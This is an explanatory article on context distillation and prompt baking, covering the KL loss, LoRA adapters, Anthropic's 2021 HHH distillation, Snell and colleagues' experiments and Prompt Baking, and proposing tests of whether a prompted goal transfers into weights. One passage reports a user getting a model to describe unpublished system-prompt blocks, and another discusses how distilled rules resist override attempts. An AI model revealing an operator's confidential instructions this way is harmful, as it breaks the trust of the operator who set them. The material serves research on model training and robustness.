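# Context distillation and prompt baking: moving a prompted objective into a model's weights

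## What context distillation does, and when a goal counts as transferred

Context distillation trains a language model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. A developer writes instructions, collects the model's replies with those instructions at the top of its input, and then trains the model to reply the same way without them. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in 2021. Developers also call it prompt distillation. Prompt baking, a 2024 version, turns any prompt into a small change to the model.

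The prompt may contain a fact, a format or a goal, and it is hardest to tell whether a goal has transferred. Suppose one model is prompted to protect people from wrong doses of medicine, and a copy is trained to imitate it without the prompt. The copy may give the same replies to every question in the training set and still not have the same goal, with the same limits and resistance to pressure.

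### Prompts, weights and adapters

A language model is a function that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce a reply, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole reply, so the model defines a probability distribution over replies. The model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that determine the function.

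A developer can therefore change what a model does by changing either its input text or its weights. The usual way to change the text is with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation, usually by the developer or by the operator, the company that builds a product on the model. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) reproduces one from ChatGPT that consists mostly of instructions to answer as concisely as possible.

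Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights through further training. *Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with prompting, which states the desired change explicitly in ordinary language. Fine-tuning conveys the change implicitly, through the statistics of many examples, and it is hard to predict which regularities in those examples the model will pick up.

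Full fine-tuning also produces a new model as large as the old one. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the common way to avoid this. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) leave each original weight matrix W₀ (d × k) unchanged and train two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), where the rank r is small. The adapted model uses W₀ + BA. For a square matrix 12,288 on a side, the width of the largest GPT-3 model, and r = 4, A and B together hold 98,304 numbers, compared with about 151 million in the full matrix. These thin matrices make up the adapter, which a developer can keep in a separate file, swap for another, or merge into the model by adding BA to W₀ and saving the result. Bhargava and colleagues store their baked prompts as LoRA adapters.

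Distillation is an older idea, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. The two normally have different weights, so the student can learn something it lacked. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) describes context distillation, in which the teacher and student start with identical weights and differ only in that the teacher's input includes the prompt.

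### The loss

Training needs a number to push down, the loss. Mu and colleagues write the loss for context distillation in essentially this form:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid c, x)\;\|\;p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, such as a user's question, and D is the pool of inputs the developer draws from. 𝔼 is the average over that pool. The prompt is c and the reply is y. The teacher is p₀, the original model with its weights held fixed, so p₀(y | c, x) is the probability that the original model gives reply y to the prompt followed by x. The student is p_θ, where θ stands for the weights being trained, and it receives only x.

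KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and putting the teacher first, as here, gives the forward KL, which *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) treats as the standard choice to improve on.

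Developers can't sum over all possible replies, so they approximate. Bhargava and colleagues sample replies from the prompted model (the teacher) and compare its next-token probabilities with the student's at each position. That is still a lot of data, since a model's vocabulary may run to 100,000 tokens, so Snell and colleagues instead estimate the teacher's probabilities from 100 sampled tokens. The approach that takes the fewest resources is to save the teacher's replies as text and fine-tune the student on them as if they were correct answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 406*, a guide for developers who use the company's training service, does this with a 70-line prompt of rules for identifying languages. None of these variants needs human labels, because the prompted model supplies the targets.

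Context distillation fails unless the prompt is absent from the student's input. *P^2O* (2026), which covers prompts that help a model solve hard training problems, explains why. If the prompt stays in the input during training, the model's behaviour with the prompt improves, and the model may keep depending on it.

### Why developers do it

The most obvious reason to distill a prompt is to save computation. Otherwise, the model has to process the system prompt on every request, and the computation for attention, which relates each token to the others, grows with the square of the input's length. Developers can store the intermediate results for a fixed prompt, but Mu and colleagues point out that these take up memory. Snell and colleagues note that the instructions and the model's written-out reasoning are sometimes more than ten times as long as the task input.

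Prompt length is another reason to use distillation. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and a long prompt leaves less room for the conversation. Distillation can also get around this limit. Snell and colleagues train one student on several prompts that would not fit into the window together. This makes the method attractive for documents too. *RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes context distillation as converting a model's token memory into memory stored in its parameters. Its teacher answers questions about a document that is never in the student's input. It is less clear how much the length of instructions still matters. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic cut 80 percent of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, because its newer models worked better with less.

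Some operators want to keep their instructions secret. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes system prompts as developer assets that often contain proprietary know-how, and discusses how an outsider can partly reconstruct them from a model's outputs. Sometimes an outsider can just ask the model. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool missing from its published prompt, and the model described further blocks of instructions that Anthropic had not published. After distillation, the prompt is no longer in the model's input, so the model cannot recite it. This hides the wording of a policy better than its content, because an outsider can still study the model's behaviour.

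The last motive is stability. Bhargava and colleagues cite earlier work in which a prompt's influence faded as the text grew longer. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), which gives three dated versions of one model's system prompt, mentions a workaround, a reminder that the company may append to a user's message to help the model keep its instructions over long conversations. A change in the weights acts at every token, however long the conversation, so its influence should fade less.

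### What developers give up

Anyone with access to a system prompt can read, edit or delete it at run time, and the change takes effect with the next request. A goal trained into the weights has no text to read or edit. To change even one exception to the goal, a developer has to collect new replies from the teacher, train again and check what else has changed. Mu and colleagues (2023) call the need to retrain for each new prompt a fundamental drawback of the approach. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) likewise argues that every new context needs its own round of optimization, which is too slow for interactive use.

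LoRA partly reduces this problem. As Hu and colleagues explain, a developer who has kept the adapter can subtract BA from the merged weights to recover W₀, which removes the entire trained-in goal. But the developer can't remove only an exemption for doctors and keep the rest, because the exemption has no row of its own in A or B. And if the merged model has been trained further, subtracting BA no longer recovers W₀.

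Anthropic often changes its models' behavior by editing their prompts, which avoids the training run that each change would require if the instructions were distilled. The Claude Opus 5 prompt dated 30 October, for example, has a section on doses of over-the-counter medicines for children that was not in the version dated 24 July 2026. The section applies only when the person says that the medicine is for a child, and it exempts healthcare professionals who ask for their work. Otherwise the model must find the product's label and report what is on it, and if it cannot find the label, it must not give a number from memory. Anthropic has also used prompts to fix problems found in its models. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did worse in some respects than their predecessors in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and the company reported that updates to its chat service's system prompt largely fixed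 this.

### What zero loss leaves open

A simplified dosing rule shows where the loss stops being informative. Suppose the system prompt is "Do not give doses of medicines; refer people to a pharmacist." With it, the model refuses dosing questions 90% of the time. Without it, the model refuses 20% of the time. Sort all replies into refusals and answers, and the divergence on one such question before training is

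$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.354 - 0.208 \approx 1.15 \text{ nats.}$$

Sorting replies into two bins ignores differences in wording, so the divergence over full replies is at least this large. Training brings the two-bin divergence to zero when the student, with no prompt, refuses 90% of the time. The student is trained to match the teacher's actual behavior, including its lapses. A student that always refused would follow the written rule better than the teacher does, but its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to replies the teacher gives 10% of the time.

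Now suppose that every question in the training pool concerned medicines for people, and that in none of them did the user mention a profession. Two students, A and B, both reach zero loss on that pool. Their refusal rates, all invented for the illustration, could still look like this:

| Question | Teacher with prompt | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose for a person (in training) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
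| Dose for a dog | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Dose for a person; user says she is a doctor | 40% | 90% | 40% |

Student B has learned a rule that covers only human medicine, so it reverts to the original model's habits when the patient is a dog. Student A handles the dog correctly but now ignores the user's profession, which the teacher takes into account even though the prompt doesn't mention doctors. The loss is an average over D, which includes neither dogs as patients nor doctors as users, so it can't distinguish the two students. Fresh test questions from the same pool wouldn't distinguish them either. If one in ten questions from real users concerned an animal and the rest resembled the training questions, student B's true loss would be about 0.115 nats, while its recorded training loss would still be zero.

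In the formula, the prompt affects the loss only through the teacher's replies to the questions in D. If the developer adds an exemption for doctors to the prompt, but no training question involves a doctor and the teacher's other replies stay the same, the loss doesn't change, so training gives the student no information about the exemption. Thinking Machines Lab lists this as a limitation of the method, noting that the student can learn only what the teacher demonstrates and that complex prompts may need many varied examples.

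Snell and colleagues guarded against a related failure. They wanted a student to perform a task when its input carried a code number, such as judging the sentiment of a text marked "[0]". If all the texts marked "[0]" in training are film reviews, the student can learn to judge the sentiment of any film review, whatever its number. They therefore mixed the kinds of text across the code numbers, so that only the number predicted the task. The same remedy applies to doses if the pool includes dogs and doctors, but it only works for distinctions that somebody thought of.

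### Behaviour and objective

Students A and B match the teacher's behaviour on the training questions. To claim that the goal itself has moved into the weights, we need a definition of a goal that covers more than those questions. Here, an objective means a tendency to steer towards some outcome across varied situations, rather than a single learned response. Refusing when a question contains a drug name and a number is a learned response. A model with the objective of keeping people from harm by wrong doses would also be careful when a user wants a short story in which a nurse reads out the dose, or when it is filling in a pharmacy order form and nobody has asked a question. It might also pursue that objective without refusing. For example, under Anthropic's rule on children's medicines, the model asks for the child's age and weight when it has neither, and looks for the label.

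Developers run into this gap outside distillation too. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists reasons why models depart from the Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. One is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. Context distillation seems particularly open to this problem. The teacher has the wording of the rule in its input each time and can apply it to a case that nobody foresaw, while the student sees only the teacher's outputs. In Snell and colleagues' set-up, the developer even removes the teacher's intermediate reasoning and trains the student on the final answer alone.

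The student's objective matters because nobody trains or tests on every possible input. If the student matched the teacher on all of them, its behaviour without the prompt would be as good as the teacher's, whatever went on inside it. Saying that the student has the objective is a hypothesis about how it will behave on the inputs that were left out. We can test this with inputs on which a student that had only learned a shallow imitation would behave differently from one that had acquired the objective.

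The fair standard for judging the student is the prompted model, not an ideal reading of the prompt. If the prompted model refuses only 90% of the requests it should refuse, or gives way to anyone who claims to be a doctor, distillation has transferred the objective faithfully when the student fails in the same cases.

### Four tests

A trained model passes the scope test if it applies the objective in the same situations as the prompted model and in no others. Student B fails because it applies the objective too narrowly, and a student that refused to say how much flour goes into a loaf would fail by applying it too broadly. To run the test, an evaluator needs questions from outside the training pool, including some that the prompt's objective covers and some that it doesn't, along with the prompted model's replies to them.

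In the override test, the evaluator adds a contrary instruction or an attack and checks whether it changes the trained model's behavior as much as the prompted model's. For example, a user may claim an emergency, or an operator may add a system prompt for a hospital whose staff need doses. How much the behavior should change depends on the kind of rule. OpenAI separates hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. If training turns a default about tone or dosing into something close to a hard rule, operators lose control that they had before. If it turns a hard rule into a default, the safeguard is weaker than its author believes. A trained model that resists attack better than the prompted one may well be the better product, but its objective has a different strength, and a developer should know that before relying on it. A user's claim to be a doctor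 belongs to the scope test if the prompt exempts health professionals, as Anthropic's does, and to the override test if it doesn't.

A reintroduction test gives the trained model its original prompt again and checks how it behaves. This matters because an operator may leave the old system prompt in place, either to be safe or because they don't know the model is baked. Low training loss doesn't predict the result, since the usual training pool has no inputs that begin with c. In the dosing example, the prompt raised the odds of refusal from 1:4 to 9:1, a factor of 36. If it had the same effect again on the trained model, the odds would rise to 324:1, and the model would refuse 99.7% of the time. If the trained model treated the prompt as redundant, the refusal rate would stay at 90%. The rate could also fall. If the trained model imitated the prompted original perfectly on every possible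 input, then with the prompt it would behave like the original model given the prompt twice.

The persistence test is whether the objective survives long conversations and further training. Most training questions are short, so the fortieth turn of a conversation falls outside the distillation data. Two models with different weights can also give identical replies now, yet the same further training may make their replies differ. Developers sometimes want to replace what a model learned earlier. Snell and colleagues, for example, use a second round of distillation to overwrite the associations from the first. A distilled safety rule is as vulnerable to later training as anything else the model has learned. By contrast, an operator can resend a prompted rule after every model update, although the updated model may respond to it differently.

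## Anthropic's helpful, honest and harmless prompt (2021)

Anthropic first used context distillation to turn a plain language model into an assistant. After pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model has only learned to continue text, so it may well continue a question with more questions. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted a model that was helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). They started with a long prompt as a simple baseline and then distilled it. Their paper introduced the term "context distillation".

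### The prompt and the training procedure

The prompt is about 4,600 words long and consists mostly of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant behaves as the researchers wanted. The GitHub user jareddk published it in *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, along with the instructions for the contractors who tested the models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a version for programming tasks. It opens with a paragraph describing an assistant that is polite, honest and careful about false information, but "doesn't let caution get too much in the way of being useful". The example conversations follow.

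The 14 conversations in the prompt show an assistant behaving well in 14 situations, and the model has to generalize from them to others. This makes the objective harder to define than a written rule about doses of medicine, which has limits that people can argue about. Readers therefore can't determine from the prompt's text whether a distilled model has the right scope.

Fine-tuning the model on the prompt itself would not have given the same result, and 4,600 words is a tiny training set. Fine-tuning changes which texts the model predicts in general, instead of giving it a particular text to continue. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its input predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the list makes the model assign a higher probability to such lists, so it doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text, although it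 will soon continue the count if the text begins one.

Bai and colleagues, who followed the 2021 method, put the HHH prompt in front of a large number of texts. Half the texts came from the pretraining data, and the researchers inserted a marker for a new human turn between the prompt and each text. The other half came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The researchers formatted these as conversations, with the question as the human's turn and a top-rated answer as the assistant's.

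The researchers then ran a model with 52 billion parameters (52B), the teacher, on each text with the prompt in place. For every token after the prompt, they stored the 50 most probable candidates and their log-probabilities. They then removed the prompt, ran the student on the same tokens and trained it to match the stored values. The loss was the KL divergence over 51 categories, one for each stored candidate and one for all other tokens together. If the top 50 hold 97% of the teacher's probability, the student should put 3% on the rest of the vocabulary, but the loss ignores how it divides that 3%.

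The shortcut saves a lot of storage. Training used 350 million tokens, which required storing about 17.5 billion probabilities, or 50 per token. Storing the full distributions over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have required a thousand times as many.

The teacher in this procedure predicts each next word of text that people wrote, instead of writing replies, and the student learns to match its probabilities. If a Stack Exchange answer is rude, the student learns what probability the prompted model gave each rude word, rather than learning to be rude. The drawback is that the student gets little training on continuing from partway through a reply that an HHH assistant would write.

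Askell and colleagues wanted a large corpus so that the student would not overfit to a few conversations. The prompt presumably changes the teacher's predictions very little on a news article, so matching the teacher on the pretraining half mostly keeps the student close to the original model. The prompt should matter more on the Stack Exchange half, where a person asks and an assistant answers. Neither half is likely to contain many people asking an assistant for help with a crime, so harmlessness probably got the least direct training of the three aims in the prompt.

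Bai and colleagues trained students of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on the predictions of the same 52B teacher. The 52B student's loss became very low because the only difference between the two models was that the teacher had the prompt. The smaller students also had to imitate a much more capable model, so their results combine the effects of context distillation and ordinary distillation.

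### How the distilled model compared

Askell and colleagues wrote an alignment evaluation with 221 pairs of replies. Each pair offers two possible endings to a short conversation, one better than the other, and a model gets it right when its probabilities favour the better reply. The prompt raised scores, more so for larger models, and distillation kept most of the benefit. They also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured how toxic the models' writing was. On both, their interventions helped larger models more.

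Contractors slightly preferred the prompted model to the distilled one. They chatted with two models at once and picked the reply they preferred at each turn. In direct comparisons of the 52B models, they chose the prompted one about 53 or 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. That is a good result for the distilled model, which no longer had 4,600 words of examples in its context. But the contractors were told to get help with any text-based task, so their choices measure helpfulness much more than how the models handled harmful requests.

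The capability tests checked for an "alignment tax", a loss of skill in exchange for better behaviour. On Lambada, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, and on a test of writing Python functions, the prompt made small models somewhat less accurate, but large models lost little or no accuracy. Bai and colleagues later found that the version of the prompt with programming examples improved a code model's results on the Python test more than their reinforcement learning did.

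These evaluations are a partial scope test. The questions came from outside the training pool, and the capability tests would have revealed if the distilled model had become too cautious to do useful work. However, similar average scores don't show that the prompted and distilled models got the same questions right. The distilled model could have become more honest and less harmless than the prompted one, or failed on a different set of requests, with little change in its overall score.

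Askell and colleagues didn't compare how the prompted and distilled models responded to contrary instructions or attacks. The following year, Bai and colleagues collected 42,000 comparisons by having crowdworkers try to provoke harmful replies from the distilled model, but they used the data to train later models. They didn't include a prompted model, so the data can't show whether distillation made the behaviour more or less robust.

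The 2021 paper comes closer to testing what happens when a distilled model is given its prompt again. The researchers added a short prompt to the distilled model and to another model that they had fine-tuned directly on the text of the long prompt. Most of the distilled model's advantage then disappeared. This may be because, as the counting example suggests, the fine-tuned model had learned how the assistant talks and only needed a cue that the conversation had begun. Distillation is therefore less useful to anyone who plans to use some prompt anyway. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the distilled model gets all 4,600 words back.

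The researchers also did not measure how well the behaviour lasted over long conversations or through unrelated training. Bai and colleagues did train the distilled model further, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose between pairs of replies, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is then rewarded for replies that the preference model scores highly. This stage also trained the assistant to be helpful and harmless, so if it still had those qualities afterwards, they could have come from either stage.

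### A general method

In 2022, Snell and colleagues generalized this procedure. The developer chooses a pool of inputs, a teacher template that adds instructions or examples to each input, a student template that adds less, and an extractor that picks out the part of the teacher's output the student should learn. In the HHH case, which is the simplest version, the student template adds nothing and the extractor keeps everything. A student template can also keep a short description of the task, so the developer can distill the explanations in a prompt and leave the rest in the prompt.

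In one experiment, the teacher works through eight-digit additions step by step on a "scratchpad", and the extractor keeps only the final number.

These selected results are percentages, except in the row on written instructions, which uses Rouge-L, a 0–100 measure of overlap with a reference answer.

| What the teacher's prompt or scratchpad supplied | Student before | Teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
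| Written task instructions | 9.0 | 43.4 | 34.7 |
| Four examples of database queries | 0.3 | 27.7 | 22.1 |
| Eight examples of database queries | 0.3 | 28.2 | 27.9 |
| Steps of eight-digit addition | 0 | 93 | 95 |
| An edited fact, asked about in new words | 34 | 73 | 79 |
| Neighbouring facts that should stay the same | 80 | 58 | 48 |

With written instructions, the student closed about three-quarters of the gap between its starting score and the teacher's. In a related experiment using explanations of why example answers were right or wrong, the student improved most on the tasks where the explanations had helped the teacher most.

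In the database task, text-to-SQL, a model turns an English question into a SQL query. Snell and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training on the same examples. Ordinary training reached 13.4% with four examples and 18.9% with eight, and distillation scored about nine percentage points higher in both cases. But the two methods involved different amounts of work. Ordinary training went over the same four or eight examples 25 times, while a distillation run in these experiments typically used 4,096 model-generated inputs. The gain comes from a teacher that can already use the examples in its prompt and apply them to many new questions.

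The distilled student reached 95%, compared with 72% for a baseline trained on the scratchpad and then the answer, and 61% for one trained on both together. Both baselines used the same addition data. The skill also transferred a little to simple addition word problems, where a larger model that had learned addition this way improved from 17% to 30%. Its accuracy on bare eight-digit sums was still only 17%.

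The experiment with edited facts is the most useful result on scope. The prompt stated a new fact and told the teacher to leave unrelated facts alone. If the edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the Louvre should stay in Paris. The student applied the new facts slightly more reliably than the teacher, but it damaged neighbouring facts more often, scoring 48% on them against the teacher's 58%. The instruction therefore affected more facts when distilled than when prompted, even though the prompt included a limit. The test covered only 34 edits, and the teacher was already poor at respecting the limit. Snell and colleagues expected better models to do better, and GPT-3 scored 75% with the same prompt, but they could not distill GPT-3 to check.

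The researchers also distilled something closer to a goal, an instruction to end a film review on a positive note. Given the openings of negative reviews, the student ended them positively 96% of the time, compared with 24% before training and 94% for the teacher. They didn't report whether the student's writing on other subjects also became more positive.

To test whether a later instruction could replace an earlier one, they returned to the students that perform a task when they see its code number. They taught a student four tasks, reassigned the code numbers among them and distilled again. When each training pool contained all four kinds of text, the student scored 70% with the new numbers, about the same as its 69% average after the first round. It scored only 16% with a wrong number, where a low score is better because the number should not trigger the task being scored. When each pool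 contained only one kind of text, the student scored 68% with the right number and 61% with the wrong one, so the replacement worked only with mixed pools. Even with mixed pools, it was less complete for choosing titles for stories, where the student still scored 44% with the wrong number.

All this concerns explicit labels for classification tasks. A persona has no code number and affects every reply, so a developer can't tell from this evidence how cleanly a second distilled persona would replace the first.

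### Before and after Constitutional AI

Some accounts, such as the online study notes *Context Distillation*, wrongly credit the method to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique for training a model with a list of written principles. That work appeared in December 2022, a year after the HHH paper. Recent research still credits the earlier work, and *Encode Once, Answer Many* cites both the 2021 paper and Snell's. Snell and colleagues write that several groups discovered variants independently. One of them, Choi and colleagues (2022), called it "prompt injection", a name that now usually refers to an attack. According to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), Choi's group distilled short prompts such as personas and trained another model to generate the inputs.

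*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) is easy to confuse with context distillation, but its student did not have to match the effect of a single prompt. The researchers had a model answer a harmful request, criticise its answer according to a principle and rewrite it, drawing the principle at random from a list of 16 for each revision. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, without the principle in its input, and followed this with reinforcement learning. In Snell's broad framework, the fine-tuning looks like context distillation with an extractor that keeps only the final rewrite.

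By then Anthropic had stopped distilling the HHH prompt as a first step. *Constitutional AI* explains that its human-feedback models started directly from pretrained ones, because reinforcement learning improved them much more than context distillation had. The prompt had been useful mainly for starting the collection of human feedback. At the start of the 2022 project, the distilled model was the only one available to crowdworkers, and their choices between its replies trained the first preference models. Those choices showed which of two replies people thought was better, which a model could not learn by imitating the prompted model. On the 2021 alignment evaluation, Bai and colleagues' preference model scored 86%, far above the distilled models.

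To shape an assistant's general character, developers have since moved to feedback and much longer documents, such as Claude's constitution, which Willison (2026) puts at over 35,000 tokens. Distilling a single prompt is still used for narrower purposes. Meta distilled a safety prompt into Llama 2 (2023), and *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* distills short system prompts for answering medical questions and judging whether a statement violates safety standards.

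## Prompt Baking (2024)

Snell and colleagues showed that context distillation works for many kinds of prompt, but they built a separate pool of inputs for each kind. In 2024 Bhargava and colleagues made it routine with a procedure that takes any prompt, needs no data specific to that prompt, and produces a LoRA adapter, often after five minutes of training. Because baking is so quick, they could also stop it halfway, add the prompt to the baked model's context, or bake the same prompt repeatedly. In several of these experiments the baked model followed the prompt more strongly than the prompted model did, which makes it harder to define a faithful copy of a goal.

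### From a prompt to an adapter

Bhargava and colleagues describe baking as an operator B, which takes weights θ and a prompt u and returns new weights θ_u:

$$\theta_u = B(\theta, u) = \arg\min_{\theta'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid u)\,\|\,P_{\theta'}(\cdot)\big)$$

This is the usual forward KL, where u is the prompt. B returns a set of weights, so a developer can apply B again to those weights, with the same prompt or a second one.

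Suppose the prompt tells the model to be always sad. Training then goes as follows:

1. Draw a question from SQuAD, a dataset of reading questions about Wikipedia articles, to open the conversation.
2. Have the original model, with the prompt, write a reply of up to T tokens.
3. Run the prompted original and the unprompted student over that same reply, and compute the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities at each position.
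4. Adjust the adapter to reduce the sum of these divergences, and repeat.

Over N replies, with x as the opening question, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\Big(P_\theta\big(y_t \mid u, x^{(n)}, y^{(n)}_{<t}\big)\,\Big\|\,P_{\theta_u}\big(y_t \mid x^{(n)}, y^{(n)}_{<t}\big)\Big)$$

The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the divergence between two distributions over whole replies equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. This equality holds only if the prompted model generated the replies, which it did not in Anthropic's 2021 procedure.

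The student also needs the teacher's probabilities for enough tokens at each position. Bhargava and colleagues baked in a prompt that told the model to return the user's words in reverse order, and varied how many of the most probable tokens they used at each position. Below a certain number, the baked model did not generalize. They suspect that more training replies could make up for using fewer probabilities. If so, fine-tuning on saved text, which keeps only one token per position, may need many more examples.

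Using the same general questions for every prompt saves work, but it suits some objectives better than others. A model prompted to be sad gives a sad answer to any question, so every reply carries information about the prompt. A rule about doses of medicine would rarely affect an answer about history or geography, so the student would presumably learn little of it.

### How close the copies come

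Bhargava and colleagues used models from Meta's Llama 3 family. With instruction prompts, the baked models performed within 8% of the prompted model on questions they had not seen. Held-out questions like these are only a weak test of scope.

"Prompt Baking" also tests prompts that contain worked examples with the reasoning written out. On six benchmarks of mathematics, programming, science and common sense, the baked models came within 1.4% of the prompted model's accuracy, averaged over three training runs. To check for damage, the paper tests each of the six baked models on all six benchmarks, where accuracy fell by at most 3.4%. These are good results for skills, but they don't show what happens with a persona or a policy, where the worry is that the behaviour will appear in tasks it was never meant for.

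To test factual knowledge, the team baked in two news items from August 2024 about Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram: his arrest in France and his release on bail. They then asked the model 20 questions they had written.

| News supplied | Prompted | Baked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Arrest only | 65% | 55% |
| Release only | 70% | 57.5% |
| Both | 80% | 77.5% |

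Each question counts for five percentage points, so the gap in the last row is half a question. The set includes a few questions about scope, such as whether French authorities had arrested Elon Musk or Jack Dorsey, but the paper gives only total scores.

The paper's examples are more informative. After baking in a headline that a typhoon was battering Japan as of 27 August, the researchers asked whether someone in Japan could go out the next day without an umbrella. The model advised against it, connecting the headline to a question that didn't mention a storm. When asked when the typhoon occurred, it said the storm had made landfall on 27 August, but the headline doesn't give a landfall date. In other preliminary tests, models tended to bring up recently baked news without being asked about it. This is a failure of scope, although a model with a headline in its prompt may do the same.

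The paper also compares the probabilities that the prompted and baked models assign to the same replies, using the "always sad" prompt. The main text reports that r², a measure of fit, rose from −16.24 before baking to 0.96 after it, but the figure caption gives 0.69 and 0.98. A squared correlation can't be negative, so the paper may use r² for two different statistics. Both pairs of values show a close fit after baking, but they differ on how close it was before.

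### Stopping early

Bhargava and colleagues tracked the "always sad" model during training with a program that scores negative sentiment. The score rose smoothly from the original model's level to the prompted model's, so a developer can keep a weaker version of the trait by stopping training partway, which the researchers call half-baking.

According to Bhargava and colleagues, the half-baked model writes moderately sad text each time. Mixing the outputs of the neutral and very sad models half and half would instead give a neutral reply on some occasions and a very sad one on others. Half-baking is useful for a persona, since finding the wording that makes a model slightly gloomier can take a lot of trial and error.

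Half-baking, or stopping training early, is less useful for anything that doesn't come in degrees. Half-baked facts sometimes led the models to invent related information. A half-baked rule about doses might produce milder warnings, or it might produce full refusals half as often, and it's unclear from the experiments which would happen. A developer who stops training early to save time could get a different policy than intended without noticing.

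### Personas in long conversations

Baking seems to help a prompted persona most in long conversations. Bhargava and colleagues used a test from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French or to be joyful. At each round, the researchers replace the latest message with a probe question, such as what a tourist does in London, and a short program scores the answer. For the French prompt, the score is the probability that the answer is in French.

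In 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, the models followed their own prompts less and the other speaker's more as each conversation went on. Li and colleagues suspected that declining attention to the system prompt was the cause. In a smaller Llama model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

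Newer models also gradually lose their assigned personas in long dialogues. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models the personas of fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, and ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The personas faded faster when the user wanted practical help than when the user asked about the character. As they faded, the models' personality scores moved towards those of the same models with no persona.

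*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models play a student with ADHD talking to a friend about school. On a 54-point symptom scale, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns. Repeating the full prompt at intervals slowed the later decline by 35 to 38%. The study used only one scenario, and language models did the scoring, but scoring errors are unlikely to explain so large a fall.

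In Bhargava and colleagues' version of the test, the prompted models declined while the baked ones stayed nearly constant at a higher level, as we would expect if personas fade because attention to the prompt falls. The result from Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggests a second reason for the difference, which is that prompted personas fade towards the model's default and baking changes that default.

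A model's default persona can also drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activations over conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it when users worked through emotional problems or discussed AI self-awareness with them. A baked persona might therefore last through many rounds of small talk but still drift in the conversations where an operator most needs it to be stable.

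The persistence test also covers further training, for which Bhargava and colleagues have only a little evidence. Baking in the news of Durov's arrest and then the news of his release did not erase the earlier news. Baking in the contradictory prompts "Joe Biden is staying in the race" and then "Joe Biden is dropping out of the race" gave a different model from baking them in the reverse order, although the paper doesn't describe the difference. Someone who puts two conflicting policies into a system prompt can add a line about which takes priority. After baking, the outcome depends on the order of training, and the finished model contains no readable record of that order.

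The paper reports no attacks on baked models and no contrary system prompts, so it has nothing to offer on the override test.

### Giving the prompt back

Bhargava and colleagues tested baked models with the original prompt added back, and these often did better than the original model with the same prompt. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the re-prompted model beat Meta's published score of 79.6% by 1.4 percentage points. This gain is small, since chance alone can move a score by a point on a test of about 1,300 problems. The gains on instruction following were often larger. Researchers who used on-policy training in 2026 found the opposite effect.

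If giving the prompt back strengthens the behaviour, a developer can bake the strengthened behaviour as well, and then do it again. Bhargava and colleagues call this prompt pursuit. In the limit, where each round is a single training step, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\bar\theta_u}(\cdot \mid u)\,\|\,P_{\theta_u}(\cdot)\big)$$

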